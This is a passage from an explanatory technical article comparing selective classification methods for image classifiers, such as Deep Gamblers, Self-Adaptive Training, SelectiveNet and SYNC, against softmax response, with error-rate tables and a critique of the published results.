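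That record makes the ideal score depend on the length of training. Imagine a group of training images that the network can't tell apart, where a share $q_k$ has the label $k$, and suppose the network minimizes its loss at every epoch. It then outputs $p_k = q_k t_k$, where $t_k$ is the target weight for images labelled $k$. Each update multiplies $t_k$ by $\alpha + (1-\alpha)q_k$, so after $n$ epochs the abstention probability is

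$$p_0 = 1 - \sum_k q_k\,\bigl(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q_k\bigr)^n$$

For any ambiguous group, this slowly approaches 1 as training continues. With the published settings, the image with one class at 90% gets 0.33, the image split evenly between two classes gets 0.78, and the three-way case gets 0.83. This order is more sensible than the one Deep Gamblers produces at $o = 2.2$. Small reversals remain possible. An image with one class at 52% and four at 12% gets 0.84, so it ranks behind the even two-way split even though its top class is more likely. As with Deep Gamblers, a network that memorizes its training labels will deviate from these ideal values.

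### The published results

Both papers reported lower error than SelectiveNet and softmax response at most coverages. These are the CIFAR-10 error rates on the answered images, in percent:

| Coverage | Self-Adaptive Training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05 | 6.12 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 95% | 3.37 | 3.49 | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
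| 80% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

At 90% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training made a third fewer errors than softmax response. At 70%, Deep Gamblers only matched softmax response, and SelectiveNet had the lowest error. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published *Deep Gamblers*, found the method simpler than SelectiveNet but very similar in approach, and called the improvement marginal.

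The first row shows the main difficulty with this comparison, which is that the new networks were already better classifiers before they declined any images. Their full-coverage error was about 6.1%, against 6.8% for the ordinary network behind the softmax response figures. Both papers copied the figures for SelectiveNet and softmax response from earlier publications and did not retrain those methods.

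On the 10,000 test images, the ordinary network used for softmax response made 679 errors and Deep Gamblers made 612, a lead of 67. At 90% coverage, softmax response made about 260 errors and Deep Gamblers about 197, a lead of 63. The thousand images that each method declined therefore contained almost the same number of errors, 419 for softmax response and 415 for Deep Gamblers. For Self-Adaptive Training, the lead grew only from 74 errors to 86.

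Despite these counts, the abstention class may rank inputs better than softmax response does. The Deep Gamblers network made fewer errors, and its abstention class caught 68% of them, while softmax response caught 62% of the ordinary network's errors. But the ordinary network's extra errors may have been on images that any good score would rank low, or they may have been confident mistakes, and the published figures don't show which. They also don't show whether the classifiers improved because of the new losses or some other difference in training.

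Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training are easier to compare with each other, because Huang and colleagues built on the Deep Gamblers code and the two methods have nearly equal errors at full coverage. Huang and colleagues attributed their improvement to using past predictions. On CIFAR-10, Self-Adaptive Training has an advantage at 90% coverage but not at 80%. Its advantage is larger on Cats vs. Dogs, where its error at 80% coverage is 0.15%, compared with 0.46% for Deep Gamblers, but that is only about 6 mistakes compared with 18 in 4,000 answers.

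The margins of error for Deep Gamblers come from networks trained with neighboring values of the payoff $o$, not from repeated runs with the same settings, so they combine the effect of changing $o$ with random variation between runs. Huang and colleagues copied these margins into a table whose caption describes all the margins as standard deviations over three trials.

If the benefit lies in the learned features, as *Deep Gamblers* proposed, softmax response should also work well on a network trained with the gambler's loss. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) included such networks when they compared 22 confidence scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Across their three training methods for convolutional networks, both simple probability scores, such as softmax response, and the learned confidence scores were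 among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Feng and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of score directly on the same trained networks.

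## Do the learned selectors beat the classifier's own confidence?

Feng and colleagues trained networks with all three methods as published. They then ranked each network's answers twice, once with its learned selector and once with softmax response. The network gives the same answers either way, so any difference in error comes from the ranking.

Switching SelectiveNet to softmax response means ignoring its selection head. For Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, it means deleting the abstention logit and recomputing the softmax over the real classes. If a network gives 45% to "cat", 5% to "dog" and 50% to abstaining, the new probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the softmax response is 0.9. It would be the same for any other abstention probability if "cat" were still nine times as likely as "dog". After the switch, only the cut-off needs recalibrating.

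The main test used ImageNet-100, with the same standard image network for every method and three training runs each. These are the error rates in percent:

| Training method | Full coverage | 80% coverage, learned selector | 80% coverage, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.32 | none | 4.99 |
| SelectiveNet | 13.77 | 6.00 | 4.47 |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.49 | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 13.58 | 5.20 | 4.46 |

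The ordinary network with softmax response had a lower error than all three learned selectors. But when every network used softmax response, the three special training methods had an error about half a percentage point lower than ordinary training. So the training reduced the error, but the learned selectors increased it by more. On the 4,000 images answered at 80% coverage, the ordinary network made about 200 mistakes with softmax response. SelectiveNet made about 179 with softmax response and about 240 with its selection head.

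Feng and colleagues concluded that these methods owe their good results to a classifier that generalizes better. The error counts for Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training fit this. Both made about 40 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network on all 5,000 test images, and about 20 fewer at 80% coverage with softmax response. Softmax response ranked the three networks about equally well, placing between 72% and 74% of each network's mistakes in the fifth of the images that it declined. The two abstention classes caught 69%. (SelectiveNet's full-coverage figure comes from a separate network, so the same count isn't possible there.)

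To explain why the selectors do worse, Feng and colleagues pointed out that a selection head or abstention output has its own parameters, which can fail to generalize even when the classifier does well. They found that SelectiveNet's selection head accepted several misclassified images to which the classifier gave a low top probability.

Softmax response works surprisingly well on Deep Gamblers networks. An ideal gambler often bets on a single class and holds back the rest of its money. Removing the abstention output leaves that class with 100% of the probability for every such image, so softmax response couldn't rank these images. In practice, softmax response ranked images better than the reservation did, so the trained networks must be far from this ideal.

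The ordinary network beat all three learned selectors at 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% coverage, but at least one learned selector did better at each of the other five levels tested below 100%. When both selection methods were applied to the same network, softmax response beat the learned selector at every coverage below 100%, except for SelectiveNet at 10%, where the network had collapsed. The benefit of training a network to abstain is less consistent. With softmax response, Deep Gamblers had no advantage over the ordinary network at 60% coverage and a slightly higher error at every level below that.

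Feng and colleagues also tried ranking by entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

For the ordinary network at 80% coverage, this raised the error from 4.99% to 5.34%. Entropy depends partly on how the probability is divided among the classes the network didn't choose, which doesn't affect whether its answer is right.

### Adding an entropy penalty

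Entropy was more useful as part of the training loss. Feng and colleagues added it to the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of Self-Adaptive Training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta H(p)$$

A two-class prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, so the penalty is lower for confident predictions. The ImageNet-100 experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, small enough for the labels to remain the main influence. At 80% coverage, the penalty reduced the error from 4.46% to 3.90% with softmax response, but only from 5.20% to 5.03% with the abstention score.

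Entropy minimization comes from semi-supervised learning, where most of the training data has no labels and the technique lets a network learn from the unlabelled part. Feng and colleagues compared the images that a selective classifier rejects to unlabelled data, because rejected images get little weight in the loss. The comparison fits SelectiveNet better than Self-Adaptive Training, the method they applied it to, because Self-Adaptive Training gives hard images as much total weight as easy ones.

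The improvement again looks like what a better classifier would produce. The penalty removed about 20 mistakes from the 5,000 answers at full coverage and about 22 from the 4,000 answers at 80% coverage.

The penalty's effect varied widely between datasets. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car and only about 40 training images of each, switching Self-Adaptive Training to softmax response lowered the error at 80% coverage from 26.86% to 26.39%. Adding the penalty lowered it further, to 20.87%. On Food-101, the switch alone lowered the error from 7.99% to 6.57%, and the penalty made no further difference. Feng and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary network trained with the penalty, so it's unclear whether the best combination needs Self-Adaptive Training.

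### The exception on CIFAR-10

The paper's abstract says softmax response does better "consistently, across all coverages and all datasets", but results in its appendix contradict this. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers had an error of 0.30% with its abstention score and 0.43% with softmax response. The abstention score also gave a lower error at four of the five other coverages tested below 100%.

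These differences are small, about 21 mistakes instead of 30 in 7,000 answers at 70% coverage. The appendix also gives a standard deviation of 0.00 for every Deep Gamblers result on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the five training runs the paper describes. Still, the results don't show softmax response performing better.

The ordinary network compared less favorably with the other methods here than on ImageNet-100. Its error at 70% coverage was 0.55%. With their learned selectors, SelectiveNet had an error of 0.42%, Deep Gamblers 0.30% and Self-Adaptive Training 0.27%. So the original claim that the complete methods beat an ordinary network with softmax response held up on the dataset where all three papers had tested it.

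### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues ran a far broader test in 2024, comparing 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets from fields such as finance and healthcare. To put easy and hard tasks on the same scale, they divided each method's error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class.

An ensemble of ten networks, which used its members' average softmax response as its confidence score, ranked first at every coverage. A single ordinary network with softmax response came close. On two-class tasks at 70% coverage, the average relative error was 0.365 for the ensemble, 0.363 for the single network, and 0.564 for Deep Gamblers, which was the worst of all 18 methods.

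Deep Gamblers was already the worst at 99% coverage, with 0.615 against 0.488 for the ordinary network. The selector hardly matters when a classifier answers nearly everything, so the training itself must have produced a poor classifier on these tasks, possibly because the payoff can't exceed 2 with two classes, and at low payoffs a network can easily reduce its loss by abstaining instead of learning. Feng and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-100.

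Most of the other differences were too small to be statistically significant. Between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied for best, depending on the coverage and the type of task. The table shows which versions of the three methods were significantly worse than the best methods in at least one of these comparisons.

| Training method | Learned selector | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | Yes | No |
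| SelectiveNet with entropy penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Self-Adaptive Training | No | No |
| Self-Adaptive Training with entropy penalty | No | No |
| Deep Gamblers | Yes | Not tested |

For plain SelectiveNet, this agrees with the advice to discard the selection head. For Self-Adaptive Training, the benchmark gives no clear reason to prefer either score. It can miss small differences between them, because each entry compares a method with the best of the 18, and two methods can both tie with the best even if one is reliably slightly better than the other. Pugnana and colleagues also trained each network only once per dataset and resampled the test data, so their tests don't account for variation between training runs.

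They found a larger difference in which inputs the methods reject. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the data, they divided that class's share of the accepted inputs by its share of all inputs. At 70% coverage, this ratio was lowest for SelectiveNet (0.375) and Deep Gamblers (0.413). With a ratio of 0.375, a class that makes up 20% of loan applicants would make up only 7.5% of those the classifier decides on.

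The problem extends beyond learned selectors, since 11 of the 18 methods had a ratio below 0.5. A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a method ranks inputs badly, because if the rarer class is harder to recognize, even a perfect ranking by the chance of error will reject more of it. A bank may still object to sending most of one group to manual review, and lowering selective risk won't solve that.

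### How much better could the ranking be?

All these comparisons set one imperfect score against another. Rabanser and Papernot instead measured how far selective classifiers fall short of the perfect ordering, and divided the shortfall into parts. Their ranking term isolates the selector's share. Let $\eta(x)$ be the chance that the classifier's answer on $x$ is right, $A$ the set of accepted inputs, and $A^\star$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. The ranking error is

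$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}[\eta(x) \mid x \in A^\star] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(x) \mid x \in A]$$

Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on the easier half of its inputs and 75% on the harder half. At 50% coverage, the best selector accepts the easier half and gets 95% accuracy. If a real selector takes a fifth of its accepted inputs from the harder half, its accuracy is 91%. Four points of its 9% error are ranking error. The other five come from ambiguous inputs or the classifier's weaknesses, and no selector can remove them at this coverage.

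Rabanser and Papernot then bounded the whole shortfall by adding terms for label noise, the classifier's limits, finite data, and practical problems such as imperfect optimization. The bound is wrong as printed, because the term for the classifier's limits compares the classifier's chance of being right with the probability of class 1. For example, if every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always answers "class 1", it falls 90 points short of the perfect ordering at 10% coverage, but the printed terms for noise, classifier and ranking add up to only 10 points. This error doesn't affect the definition of ranking error.

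In the paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, Self-Adaptive Training came slightly closer to the perfect ordering than ordinary training with softmax response, and ensembles of five networks came closer still. Because the benchmark adjusts for accuracy at full coverage, this suggests that Self-Adaptive Training does more than produce a better classifier. But the paper doesn't specify whether the answers were ranked by the abstention score or by softmax response, so the result doesn't show which of the two accounts for the improvement.

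A further experiment by Rabanser and Papernot tested whether the networks contain information about their mistakes that their confidence scores don't reflect. They trained each classifier on 80% of the training images, then trained a small second network on the other 20% to predict from the classifier's internal features whether its answer would be wrong. On CIFAR-100, the second network gained a clear advantage over the ordinary classifier's own confidence during training, but almost none over Self-Adaptive Training or an ensemble. On Stanford Cars, it gained some advantage over Self-Adaptive Training too.

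The second network also gains an advantage when the classifier is merely overconfident, so the advantage doesn't measure ranking alone. But overconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the advantage remained after temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number.

A selector can instead be trained on held-out images, where the classifier makes realistic mistakes. Two methods by Franc and colleagues do this by training the classifier on half of the data and using the other half to learn where it goes wrong. They had the worst average results on tasks with more than two classes in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark. At 99% coverage their relative errors were about 0.25 and 0.26, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary network with softmax response, so losing half the training data probably made the classifier worse. At 70% coverage one of the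 two had not improved, while softmax response had reached 0.13.

Softmax response has known weaknesses. One comes from label smoothing, a common training technique that replaces a target of 100% for the true class with something like 90% and spreads the rest over the other classes. This tends to hold down the top logit most on inputs that the network classifies correctly, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Changing the score after training can repair much of this damage. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* recommends dividing the logits by a measure of their size and using the largest result as the score. Data that differs from the training set is a harder problem. Rabanser and Papernot found that the shortfall from the perfect ordering grew as they tested on more heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Pugnana and colleagues found that even their best-ranked ensemble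 accepted 35% of images made of random pixels, averaged over datasets and target coverages. None of the methods they tested, including the learned selectors, rejected all the random images on every dataset.

### A selection head that imitates softmax response

The best evidence for a learned selector comes from SYNC, the version of SelectiveNet that Mishra and colleagues trained to match its selection values to softmax response. These are some of their error rates on ImageNet-100, in percent:

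| Coverage | SYNC, selection head | SYNC, softmax response | SelectiveNet, softmax response | Deep Gamblers, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.61 | 11.41 | 11.25 | 11.81 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 5.60 | 4.51 | 6.17 |
| 20% | 1.27 | 2.33 | 0.93 | 2.67 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

From 90% to 30% coverage, the SYNC selection head beat both older methods with softmax response. At 20% and 10%, it lost to SelectiveNet with softmax response. On SYNC's own networks, it beat softmax response at every coverage from 90% to 20%, even though it was trained partly to imitate that score. It was also trained with SelectiveNet's original loss, so it may have learned something about hard images that the top probability doesn't reflect. Mishra and colleagues did not test this.

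The networks in the SYNC comparison were much weaker than those of Feng and colleagues. At full coverage on ImageNet-100, SYNC's error was 20.19%, while Feng and colleagues' ordinary network had 14.32%. At 80% coverage, that ordinary network, using softmax response, made fewer than half as many errors as SYNC. The SYNC comparison also leaves out Self-Adaptive Training and includes ordinary training only at full coverage. So it isn't clear that the SYNC selection head would keep its advantage on a well-trained network.

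The results on CIFAR-100 were less favorable to the SYNC selection head, which did worse than both older methods with softmax response at coverages from 90% to 70% and better at 60% and below. The main comparison used different settings for SYNC's two scores. When Mishra and colleagues used the ImageNet-100 setting for both, softmax response did better at all four reported coverages below 100%. At 60% coverage, its error was 5.95%, compared with 8.90% for the selection head.

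On Stanford Cars, the choice of selector hardly mattered for SYNC, whose error at 80% coverage was 27.71% with the selection head and 27.72% with softmax response. The original SelectiveNet's selection head beat softmax response on that dataset by at most about half a percentage point at coverages from 40% to 20%.
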